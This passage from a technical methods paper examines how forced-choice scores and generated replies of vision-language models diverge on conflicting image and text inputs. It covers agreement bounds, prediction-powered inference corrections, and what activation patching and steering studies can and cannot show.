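### How agreement limits the error in a rate

Suppose both measures give an answer on the same n items. Let a be the number of items where both follow the text and d the number where both follow the image. Let b be the number where the forced choice follows the text but the written answer follows the image, and c the number where the reverse happens. Then

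sign rate = (a + b)/n

generated rate = (a + c)/n

sign rate − generated rate = (b − c)/n

Only items on which the two measures disagree can make their deference rates differ. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel, so the rates differ only when one direction is more common. The difference cannot exceed the share of items on which the measures disagree, (b + c)/n.

At 75% agreement, the difference can be up to 25 points in either direction. Each row below describes 1,000 items with 75% agreement and a sign rate of 70%.

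| b | c | Sign rate | Generated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 125 | 70% | 70% |
| 185 | 65 | 70% | 58% |
| 250 | 0 | 70% | 45% |
| 0 | 250 | 70% | 95% |

The second row is the invented table used earlier to explain kappa. A researcher who knew only the sign rate and the agreement could not tell these four cases apart, even though the model follows the text far more often than not in one case and less than half the time in another.

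Agreement was 75.4% on the arithmetic conflicts of Ghosh and colleagues, so a forced deference rate there could be off by up to 24.6 points. On the single-letter prompts, agreement was 96.6%, which limits the error to 3.4 points. Readers can't work out the actual error in the rates because neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Barua and colleagues publish b and c separately, though the two counts would fit on one line.

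The two counts also give the uncertainty of the difference. For one observation per item, its standard error is

√{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n}

For the second row of the table, this is 1.5 points, so the 12-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 15 points.

Matching deference rates don't show that forced choices match free answers on single items. If the model follows the text on half of the items under both measures, the two measures could still disagree on every item.

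### When a change keeps its direction

Many studies care less about the level of a deference rate than about how it changes, for example when the image becomes blurred. Let B = (b − c)/n be the error of the sign rate in one condition. Between conditions 1 and 2,

change in sign rate = change in generated rate + (B₂ − B₁)

A constant error in the sign rate does not affect the measured change. If the sign rate rises from 70% to 80% and is 12 points too high both times, the generated rate also rises by 10 points, from 58% to 68%. But if the error grows from 12 points to 25, the generated rate falls from 58% to 55% even though the sign rate rises.

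Whether the error stays stable depends on how the condition changes the margins. Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution and written reasoning moves every margin one unit towards the image, so the model writes the text answer only when the forced margin is above 1.

| Forced margins | Sign rate | Generated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 69% | 31% |
| Mean 1.0, standard deviation 1 | 84% | 50% |
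| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 2 | 60% | 40% |

The levels are badly wrong in every row. From the first row to the second, all margins move towards the text, and both rates rise. From the first row to the third, the margins spread out around the same mean, and the rates move in opposite directions. So a researcher can trust the direction of a change more when nearly all the margins have moved the same way. A plot of the margins in both conditions would show whether they have.

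Agreement rates alone are rarely enough to establish the direction of a change in the deference rate. The error in each condition can be as large as the disagreement rate, so the direction is certain only if the sign rate changes by more than the sum of the two disagreement rates. In the arithmetic study, disagreement was 23.2% with both sources clean and 31.4% with the text degraded, so the sign rate would have to change by more than 54.6 points. This threshold assumes the worst case, but the rise in disagreement is a reason not to assume that the error is the same in both conditions.

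The chart conflicts in the same study allow a direct comparison between the margin and written choices. The table splits each of Ghosh and colleagues' contrasts into two shifts towards the clean source, one when the chart is heavily degraded and one when the report is. For each, it gives the median shift in the margin, in log-probability per token, and the average change in written choices, in percentage points.

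| Model | Margin, chart degraded | Margin, report degraded | Written, chart degraded | Written, report degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 2.96 | 1.69 | 92.9 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.24 | 1.78 | 95.7 | 3.7 |
| Idefics3-8B | 7.38 | 4.48 | 72.2 | 24.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 2.75 | 1.51 | 92.5 | 4.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 1.98 | 1.59 | 80.8 | 17.8 |

The two shifts in each of the ten pairs have the same direction, which is good evidence for using margins to detect a change. But degrading the report moved the margins 55% to 80% as far as degrading the chart did, and the written choices only 4% to 34% as far.

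The difference arises because a rate can't go above 100% or below 0%, so the two written changes for a model can't add up to more than 100 points. In the table they add up to between 97 and 99. The written choices therefore moved almost as far as they could in both directions, and the split between the columns depends almost entirely on where the model started. Qwen2-VL-2B must have followed the report on between 5% and 7% of clean items, so it could move at most 7 points further towards the chart.

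The same arithmetic explains the result for InternVL2-8B, the only open model whose written answers reacted more to a degraded report. Its changes were 28.6 and 67.6 points, so it must have followed the report on 68% to 71% of the clean items. A different starting preference alone could explain its opposite result, even if it responds to damage in the same way as the other models.

### Replies that match neither answer

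If T replies follow the text, V follow the image and U are undecidable, the usual rate is T/(T + V). The share of all items on which the model follows the text, if someone could resolve every unclear reply, lies between

T/(T + V + U) and (T + U)/(T + V + U)

The lower bound is the deference rate if none of the undecidable replies follow the text, and the upper bound is the rate if all of them do. The bounds therefore differ by the share of replies that are undecidable.

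Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model*, publish enough data to compute these bounds. They wrote texts that contradict 2,000 photographs on details such as colour, number and activity, then asked each model two-option questions, with the options in both orders. If the model chose the same letter both times or gave an irrelevant reply, they classed the item as "Others" and excluded it from their main ratio. In the table, the "Others" share is 100% minus the published text and image shares.

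| Model | Text | Image | Others | Text rate without Others | Bounds with Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-next-7B | 77.5% | 7.2% | 15.3% | 91.5% | 77.5% to 92.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81.3% | 14.4% | 4.3% | 85.0% | 81.3% to 85.6% |
| InternVL3-9B | 48.6% | 34.0% | 17.4% | 58.8% | 48.6% to 66.0% |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.5% | 45.8% | 16.7% | 45.0% | 37.5% to 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.4% | 52.2% | 12.4% | 40.4% | 35.4% to 47.8% |

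Qwen2.5-VL-7B favours the image no matter how the dropped items are treated. For the two InternVL3 models, the bounds include 50%, so the data don't show whether they favour the image or the text overall. Dropping the unclear items also affects comparisons between models. LLaVA-next-7B looks more deferential to the text than LLaVA-1.5-13B (91.5% against 85.0%), but it gave a consistent text answer on fewer questions.

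The two denominators are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues cite a "Vision Ratio" of 14.4% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which is the image answer's share of all questions. Their formula leaves out the dropped items and gives 15.0%. The error matters little here because few items were dropped, but for LLaVA-next-7B the two versions of the text rate differ by 14 percentage points.

Knowing why a reply is undecidable can narrow the bounds. If the model kept the same letter on every item in "Others", half of its replies to those items gave the text answer, and the text share of all replies would be 85.2% for LLaVA-next-7B and 83.5% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. The published shares don't separate same-letter replies from irrelevant ones, so these figures are only plausible middle values.

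When many replies are undecidable, the bounds become too wide to be useful. In the arithmetic study, about 40% of trials had a usable comparison, so if the text rate were 70% among those trials, the rate across all trials could be anywhere from 28% to 88%. Many of the other replies are probably calculation errors, so it would be more honest to report them as a third share than to divide them between the other two.

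Dropping unclear replies can also reverse the direction of a change between conditions. For example, a model might give 50 text answers, 30 image answers and 20 unclear replies on 100 clean items, then 40, 10 and 50 when the image is blurred. The text rate among decidable replies rises from 62.5% to 80%, even though the model gives fewer text answers. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this on their charts by keeping only items with a decidable answer in all the conditions they compare. This keeps the items the same across conditions, but the result applies only to items that a model can still answer clearly under heavy damage.

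Sometimes the remaining class has a meaning of its own. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text on 13.7% of Lu and colleagues' items, but on 28.6% of those where it followed either the text or the image. The rest of its answers, more than half of the total, came from common knowledge. Upper and lower bounds would hide this by treating those answers as uncertain when they are not.

The two rates differ by (b − c)/n only if they cover the same items. If the sign rate covers all items and the generated rate covers only the decidable ones, the gap between them reflects both disagreement between the measures and the difference in items.

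### Correcting the rate with some generated replies

A researcher who has many forced scores can generate replies for a random sample of the items, measure the error on that sample and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this method, called prediction-powered inference, for studies with many machine predictions and few trusted measurements. They note that for an average it matches the "difference estimator" of survey statistics. Here the forced scores are the predictions and the generated replies are the trusted measurements.

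Let f be 1 if the forced choice follows the text and 0 if it follows the image, and let y be the same for the written answer. N items have only forced scores, and another n items from the same pool have both. The corrected rate and its standard error are

corrected rate = (average of f over the N items) − (average of f − y over the n items)

standard error = √[Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N]

The correction removes the bias no matter how good or bad the forced scores are. Suppose the forced choice follows the text on 70% of 10,000 items. On another 400 items, chosen at random, the written answers follow the text 12 points less often than the forced choices do. The corrected rate is then 70% minus 12 points, or 58%.

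If the measures disagree on 25% of items, as in the invented table, Var(f − y) is 0.25 − 0.12² = 0.2356. The standard error is then √(0.2356/400 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.0247, or about 2.5 points. The 400 written answers alone have a variance of 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436 and give the same standard error, √(0.2436/400) = 0.0247, so adding the 10,000 forced scores does not make the estimate more precise.

The simple correction fails to help because it gives the forced scores full weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ:

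tuned rate = (average of y over the n items) + λ × (average of f over the N items − average of f over the n items)

Setting λ to 0 leaves out the forced scores, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction. The second term adjusts for chance in which items were sampled. Suppose the forced choices follow the text on 72% of the 400 items, compared with 70% of the 10,000, and the written answers follow it on 60% of the 400. The sample then seems to contain slightly too many items on which the model follows the text. The estimate is 60% with a λ of 0, 59% with a λ of 0.5, and 58% with a λ of 1.

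When N is very large, the variance of the tuned rate is

[Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, f) + λ² Var(f)] / n

This is smallest at λ = Cov(y, f)/Var(f), the slope of a regression of y on f. Substituting that value gives

Var(y) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the written and forced choices. The squared correlation appears because it is the share of the variation in the written answers that a straight-line prediction from the forced choices removes. Only the unexplained part still has to average out over the generated sample.

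In the example, both choices follow the text on 51.5% of items, so the covariance is 0.515 − 0.70 × 0.58 = 0.109. The correlation is 0.109/√(0.21 × 0.2436) = 0.48, and its square is 0.23. The best λ is about 0.5, which reduces the standard error from 2.5 points to about 2.2. The formula also explains why the simple correction, which uses full weight, barely helps. It beats the written answers alone only if Var(f) is less than twice the covariance, and here Var(f) is 0.210 and twice the covariance is 0.218.

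*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses such gains as an effective sample size, the number of trusted measurements that would give an equally narrow interval on their own, which is about 515 in the example. If the 10,000 forced scores already exist, the gain requires no more model runs. If not, generating another 115 replies would be simpler and give the same precision.

When each measure follows the text on half of the items, their correlation is 2A − 1, where A is the agreement between them. The number of generated replies needed then falls by a fraction of about (2A − 1)².

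| Agreement | Generated replies saved |
|---|---|
| 75% | 25% |
| 82% | 41% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 81% |

At the agreement rates published for conflicts between images and texts, forced scores would thus reduce the number of replies needed by roughly a quarter to two-fifths. Large reductions occur on prompts where the two measures almost always agree, but the uncorrected rate was already nearly right for those prompts.

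Using the margins instead of only their signs can improve on this. Emmenegger (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, proves that recalibrating the predictions can beat the tuned method only if their relation to the truth is nonlinear. Recalibrating signs gains nothing, because any function of two values is linear, but recalibrating margins can help because agreement rises with margin size. If choices were evenly split within each third of the margins, Barua and colleagues' agreement rates for Qwen2.5-VL-3B in each third imply that the signs alone would reduce the number of replies needed by 39%, and signs weighted by third would reduce it by 44%.

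The tuned method works less well in small samples, because the researcher has to estimate λ from the same few replies. *PPI++* claims that its intervals always improve on those from the trusted measurements alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this holds only as samples become large. For normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.05 for 400 replies and 0.24 for 20. Reusing the sample can also make the reported interval too narrow. In one of their tests on protein data, with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 measurements, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. As a remedy, they estimate λ on one half of the sample, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results.

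The same method works for a change between conditions if the researcher generates replies to the same items in both. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives the saving for differences between two translation systems, with human ratings as the trusted measurement. The saving is again a squared correlation, but between the difference in metric scores and the difference in human ratings, instead of between the scores and ratings themselves.

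That correlation can be low even when the forced scores match the overall change exactly. Suppose the forced and written choices agree on all of 100 clean items. Blurring the image then switches the forced choice to the text answer on 20 items and the written choice on 20, but only 8 items are in both sets. Both rates rise by 20 points, yet the correlation between the changes is 0.25 and the saving is about 6%. The saving depends on the square of the correlation, so the sign doesn't matter. Gao and colleagues point out that even a score negatively correlated with human ratings can save work.

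If a researcher drops undecidable replies from the 400 generated answers, the correction mixes two populations, because the average over the 10,000 forced scores still includes items whose replies would have been undecidable. To avoid this, the researcher can set y to 1 for a text answer and 0 for everything else, estimate the text share of all replies, do the same for the image answer, and divide only at the end.

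When one conflict appears at several levels of blur, its results are not independent, so standard errors must be clustered by conflict. The correction applies only to the model, prompt and decoding settings that produced the generated replies. Subtracting a 12-point error measured on clean images from the rate on blurred ones assumes that the error is the same in both conditions, so each condition needs its own generated replies.

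## What white-box findings based on forced scores show

A deference rate describes a model's choices, but to explain how the network makes them, researchers read or change its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. These white-box findings usually rest on forced scores or the logits behind them, so whether they apply to a model's replies depends on how well those scores predict the replies.

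### Reading and changing activations

The models in these studies are transformers, which process text and image tokens through a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention heads move information between token positions, and blocks called MLPs transform the state at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into logits for the next token.

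A linear probe tests what information the hidden states contain. The researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the states at one layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict a property such as an object's colour. If the classifier does well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the property can be read from the states. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used images of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. In all seven of the smaller models they probed, the classifiers already had an AUC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the network.

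Token position affects a probe's results, as it does a forced score. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) trained probes to identify which of four emotions an image conveyed. At the first token of the model's answer, accuracy was already 66% before any layer had processed it, because that token contained the answer. At the last token of the prompt, accuracy at the same depth was 25%, which is chance.

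Activation patching tests whether changing the hidden states changes the outcome. For the banana, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the blue banana and record its answer or its preference margin.
2. Run it on a yellow banana with the same question and save the hidden states.
3. Run it on the blue banana again, but replace some of the states with the saved ones and let the computation continue.
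4. Compare the outcome with the first run.

Steering adds a direction to the hidden states instead of replacing them. The researcher averages the states over many inputs of one kind, subtracts the average for another kind, and adds a multiple of the difference d while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

The constant α sets the strength. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken individual attention heads. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) multiplied one head's output by constants from −10 to 10. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) changed how much attention 40 selected heads paid to the image and the text.

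### Why the outcome is usually a margin

Most single components have a small effect. A patch that moves the margin from 3.0 to 2.8 leaves the written answer unchanged, so a researcher who looked only at answers would miss the effect. The margin is also free of sampling noise, although greedy decoding is too. All 65 test cases got the same result across eight unmodified runs of Zhou's system, which writes a report under greedy decoding before it scores any answers.

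The margin also has a gradient, as noted earlier, so researchers can estimate the effects of many components at once. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, studied models that receive speech and a written transcript. They wanted to know which components mattered for answering from each source, and patching every component separately would have taken too many runs. They estimated the effects from the gradient of the logit difference m:

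estimated effect = (a_clean − a_altered) · ∂m/∂a

Here a_clean is a component's activation on the original input, and a_altered is its activation on the input with a key fact changed. If the two differ by 0.4 and the margin rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.2. One backward pass gives this slope for every component. Cho and colleagues averaged the slope over five points between the two inputs because it can change between them.

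They then checked the selected components, which they call a circuit. They kept the circuit's activations from the original input, replaced all the others with activations from the altered input, and computed how much of the original margin survived:

share recovered = (m_patched − m_altered) / (m_clean − m_altered)

If the original margin is 4, the altered one −2 and the patched one 2.8, the circuit recovers 4.8 of the 6 points lost, or 80%. This was the threshold for accepting a circuit. Circuits with 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox reached it.

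Because the normalising term cancels, these calculations work equally well when the model is about to write neither answer.

### Four claims of increasing strength

White-box studies can support four different claims:

1. The activations contain some piece of information.
2. Changing a component moves the preference margin.
3. The change is large enough to reverse the forced choice.
4. The model writes a different answer.

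Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. The ScienceQA probes described earlier recovered the correct option from states where the forced choice was usually wrong, so the first claim can hold even when the information barely influences the choice.

The gap between the second and third claims depends on how close the items are to a tie. Suppose positive margins favour the text answer, and a patch moves every margin by 0.5 towards the image answer. An item at 0.3 drops to −0.2 and flips to the image answer, while an item at 2.0 drops to 1.5 and still favours the text. Only items between 0 and 0.5 flip, and the table shows how many do so in three invented sets of normally distributed margins.

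| Margins before the patch | Average shift | Forced choices that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.5 | 34% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Mean 4, standard deviation 1 | 0.5 | 0.02% |

The component looks decisive on the first set and irrelevant on the third, even though its effect on the margin is the same. A few extreme items can also dominate an average shift, as they can an average margin. Reporting the margins before and after the patch would distinguish these cases.

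Sampled replies change more gradually. When the model answers immediately with a single token, the shift of 0.5 lowers the text answer's share of replies from 62% to 50% on an item with a margin of 0.5, and from 98.2% to 97.1% on one with a margin of 4.

Reversing which option has the higher forced score can leave the model's freely generated reply unchanged. Both options may be improbable at the position where they are scored, or the model may first write a sentence that determines its answer.

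### What the conflict studies measured

Most white-box studies of conflicting inputs provide their strongest evidence for the second or third claim. *When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) only observed the network, using the logit lens to read the favoured answer at each layer. The other four studies also changed the activations.

| Study | Conflict | What the researchers changed | Outcome | Check on written text |
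|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | image and caption | output of one attention head | next token | first token of the answer only |
| Zhang and colleagues | image and text | nothing | top answer and margin at each layer | final answer token only |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | image and expectation | hidden states | final logits, then changes in output | short answers, with the scoring not spelled out |
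| Ortu and colleagues | image and expectation | attention of 40 heads | which of two tokens has the higher logit | captions, for fluency |
| Cho and colleagues | speech and transcript | circuits and audio activations | choice between A and B | generated A or B, without the interventions |

Hua and colleagues paired photographs with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four models to report either the image or the caption. After the early layers, probes recovered both the image's label and the caption's label with very high accuracy, whichever source the question was about. In the last layers, other probes detected almost perfectly whether the two sources matched. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report the image when asked for the caption, even though they had the information needed to answer correctly.

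Multiplying the output of one attention head by 10 in Qwen2.5-VL raised its accuracy at reporting images from 34.5% to 47.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On another set, Pascal VOC, the same change lowered its accuracy at reporting captions from 86.0% to 55.0%. A different head had the opposite effect, so single heads can push the model towards the image or the caption regardless of which one the question asks about.

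The outcome there was the next token, which is closer to a reply than a comparison of two logits is. But the token can be a fragment, such as the "F" of "Frog", and the researchers removed items whose two answers began with the same token. If the model normally opened with a full sentence, the test wouldn't show which animal the sentence would name.

Zhang and colleagues asked why models seem undecided on some conflicts. They measured the entropy H of the model's answer from each source alone and computed

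relative uncertainty = 2(H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

Entropies of 0.9 for the text and 0.3 for the image give a value of 1.0, meaning that the text is harder for the model. Each model has a balance point at which it follows the text and the image equally often. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the favoured answer switched between the two sources an average of 1.43 times across the layers on items near that point, compared with 0.71 times on clearer items.

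They conclude that this oscillation explains the model's indecision. The data also fit a simpler account. If the two sources nearly balance, the margin stays close to zero, and small contributions from individual layers will change its sign. The switches could be a by-product of that balance rather than the cause of the indecision. Separating the two accounts would take an intervention that reduces the switching without moving the final margin.

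### A winning token that the model may not write

Ortu and colleagues gave models images of strange scenes, each with an unfinished sentence. An image of a wolf howling at the sun came with "The wolf is howling at the", and the two candidates were "moon" and "sun". They counted an item as factual if the expected word, here "moon", had the higher logit. They selected 20 attention heads that favoured the expected word and 20 that favoured the image's word, then strengthened the first group's attention to the text and weakened the second group's attention to the image.

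At full strength, the intervention raised the share of factual items from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 18% to 83% in Gemma3. Reversing it lowered LLaVA-NeXT's share to 16%. Applying the same changes to 100 random heads had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that the selected heads influence which of the two words scores higher.

The evidence about what the model would write is much weaker. In LLaVA-NeXT, the full intervention made the expected word beat its rival more often, but the word's average rank in the whole vocabulary fell from 3rd to 31st. A few items with very poor ranks could account for much of that drop, but a researcher would need the option mass or the actual next token to find out.

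The intervention is also extreme. It multiplies the image attention of one group of heads by 1 − λ and the text attention of the other group by 1 + λ. At λ = 3, these factors are −2 and 4. Ordinary attention weights are never negative, but the factor of −2 makes the first group's image weights negative. Those heads then subtract image information from their output, which goes further than ignoring the image.

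Ortu and colleagues generated captions to choose a safe strength. The captions were still coherent at λ = 3 but broke down into repeated fragments at λ = 10. The coherent captions show that the model could still write at λ = 3, but they don't show that it would write "moon". Ortu and colleagues leave free-form generation to future work.

### Where logits and outputs give different rates

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues use both kinds of measurement, though they did not plan to compare them. They count how often the image's colour has a higher final-layer logit than the expected colour, then report how patching and steering affect the model's output. For each model, the share of outputs that followed the image before patching equals the share of all outputs that flipped divided by the share of image-following outputs that flipped.

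| Model | Image colour ahead in final logits | Output follows image before patching | Accuracy before steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 91% | 83% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 75% | 88% | 88.4% |
| InternVL2 | 58% | 80% | 83.6% |

The last two columns agree to within 4 points. For InternVL2, the first column is at least 22 points lower than either, and the models rank differently in it. The three columns also use different samples, of 493, 100 and 293 images respectively, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. The researchers don't explain the gap. The most likely reason is that the last two columns describe written answers, because the steering stays active while the model generates.

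The first column could mislead because, for InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, it compares two words that the model was unlikely to write next. The logit for the image's colour ranked between 69th and 559th among all tokens at the scored position.

This affects one of the paper's main findings. Across seven models, the final logit gap correlates with success at 0.847, while the strength of the visual signal in earlier layers correlates at only 0.198. But success here means that the image's colour has the higher final logit, so the first correlation is between the average size of a gap and how often that same gap is positive. A high value is expected. The low correlation for earlier layers is more informative, as is the finding that probes decode the image's colour about equally well whether or not that colour has the higher final logit.

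Patching the hidden states at every token position changed 60% to 84% of outputs from the image's colour to the expected one. However, once every position holds a state from the yellow-banana run, the remaining layers receive the same input as in that run, so the next token has to be the same too. This is true at any layer, so the result can't show that the chosen layer is special.

Patching only the image tokens is a better test, because the text positions keep their states from the blue-banana run. This flipped 77% of outputs in LLaVA-v1.5, compared with 78% for the full patch, and 57% in Qwen2-VL, compared with 82%. Patching only the text tokens flipped at most 2%. So at the patched layer, most of the information that decides the colour is still at the image positions.

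### A conflict test repeated with generated replies

Cho and colleagues' main experiments use questions with two options, one supported by the recording and one by the transcript. Removing the text circuit raised the share of audio-supported answers from 0.33 to 0.82 in Qwen2-Audio on items where the sources used opposite adjectives, and from 0.37 to 0.92 in Ultravox. The scoring allowed only the two labels, so every answer that stopped following the text counted as following the audio. A model whose text processing had broken down would still have been assigned one of the two labels.

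They also repeated the conflict test under what they call free generation, using natural voices in eight languages. The preference for text mostly persisted. When the recording came before the transcript, Qwen2-Audio followed the text in 64% to 76% of cases, depending on the language. When the transcript came first, it followed the text less than half the time in seven of the eight languages. Order had a similar effect when they restricted the labels, but those tests used synthetic voices, so the two sets of rates don't give a clean comparison of scoring and generation.

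These replies are free only in a limited sense, because the reply format asks for a short record in which the answer must be A or B. In every row of the results, the text and audio shares add up to 100%, so no share is left for replies that point out the contradiction. By contrast, *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies counting questions in which the prompt states a wrong number, and it plots the share of outputs with the prompt's number separately from the share with the true count. An output with any other number counts towards neither.

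The repeated test confirms that the models often prefer text when they generate a letter. It doesn't test the circuits, because the researchers removed nothing from the network in these runs. Cho and colleagues warn that deleting circuits usually doesn't work in free-form generation because it damages the model's language. They instead copied audio activations from late layers into earlier ones, which raised the average share of audio answers from 0.35 to 0.46.

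### Scoring fixed strings while steering

Zhou makes the most explicit case for forced scores in this kind of work. Zhou tests whether a direction associated with fear can make a model more likely to declare earthquake-damaged buildings unsafe. Qwen2.5-VL-7B first writes a structured report on photographs of a building, then receives that report along with similar cases and inspection rules. The software then scores three complete labels, for green, yellow and red, by their summed log-probability after a fixed opening.

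Zhou avoids reading the label from free text because steering can change a model's wording without changing its judgement, or stop it from producing a readable label. In several conditions that the study rejected, between 75% and 89% of the written reports hit the length limit. Dropping unreadable replies would leave different buildings in different conditions. Scoring the same three strings each time keeps the comparison on the same buildings.

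Of the 65 test buildings, 37 were unsafe. Without steering, the model labelled 10 buildings red, all correctly. With the fear direction added, it labelled 38 red, of which 28 were unsafe. With a random direction of the same size, it labelled 14 red, and with a happiness direction it found one more unsafe building than without steering. The fear direction made the model more likely to choose red but no better at telling unsafe buildings from the others, since 10 of the extra labels were wrong.

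Zhou then applied the steering to one stage at a time. Steering only the written report produced 17 of the 18 additional correct red labels, and steering only the scoring stage produced one. This rules out one worry about the forced score, that the fear direction simply made a word like "Unsafe" more probable, because steering the scoring stage should then have had a large effect.

The argument for forced scoring is also weaker in the condition that matters most. When Zhou steered only the report, the model was no longer steered by the time it reached the labels. It could have written its own label without the problems that steering causes, and Zhou could have read it.

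The results all use forced labels, so they don't show how often the model would have written "red". Forced scoring also returns a label when the written reply is unusable, so it can hide damage as well as avoid noise. Zhou's software saves a free-text answer of up to 256 tokens for each case, along with the label extracted from it. Reporting the share of readable answers and a table comparing forced and written labels for each condition would show whether the effect also appears in the written answers.

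The first stage already provides evidence about generation, because steering changed the reports the model wrote. Adding and subtracting the fear direction both raised the average severity of the damage described, but they moved the final labels in opposite directions.

### Following an intervention through the reply

A researcher can test the fourth claim directly by keeping the intervention active while the model writes and then reading the answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues do this with steering, adding the direction at every token position and every generation step. For InternVL2, steering corrected 16 of 293 answers and made 6 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 3.4 points. Across three models, the gains at the best of five tested layers ranged from 1.4 to 3.8 points. These figures are probably a little optimistic because they come from the best layer in each model. They are also far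 smaller than the patching effects, so a large effect from one kind of intervention guarantees little about the effect of another.

An intervention at the last token of the prompt is a weaker test if the reply is long, because it acts directly only on the first word. If the model begins with "The banana is", it chooses the colour three tokens later, at a position where the researcher hasn't intervened. The earlier change can still influence that choice through the words already written and their stored activations, but the researcher would have to repeat the intervention at each new token to keep its direct effect.

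An intervention can also change the answer by changing what the model writes first. In the earlier chart example, the model gave the chart's value with probability 0.90 after describing the chart and 0.20 after restating the report. Suppose steering makes it describe the chart in 40% of replies instead of 70% and leaves those two probabilities alone. The chart's value falls from 69% of replies to

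0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 48%

Forced scores taken after either opening would show no effect at all.

Researchers can combine the two approaches by letting the model write a reply and then feeding that reply back in. With the same software and settings, this reproduces the activations from the original generation, so researchers can compute margins and gradients at the point where the answer appears. Each analysis describes only one reply, so they have to repeat it on many sampled replies, including those that give neither answer, to describe the model's usual behaviour.

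FG-TRACER, a method built for free-form text, traces how information from the image and the prompt reaches each word as the model writes, not just a single scored position. In a conflict, this analysis could separate the words that describe the image from the word where the model commits to an answer.

A less demanding option is to add up the attention from the current position to the image tokens at each step and plot the total along the reply. Ortu and colleagues measured this total for a single step. The heads that favoured the image's word directed about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with 22% for the average head.

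High attention to the image doesn't prove that a head is needed for seeing. Ortu and colleagues suppressed the same heads' attention to the image on POPE, a set of questions about whether objects are present, and accuracy didn't change, though it fell to chance when they removed the image. An attention curve can suggest where in a reply the image matters, but testing this requires blocking that attention during generation and comparing the replies.
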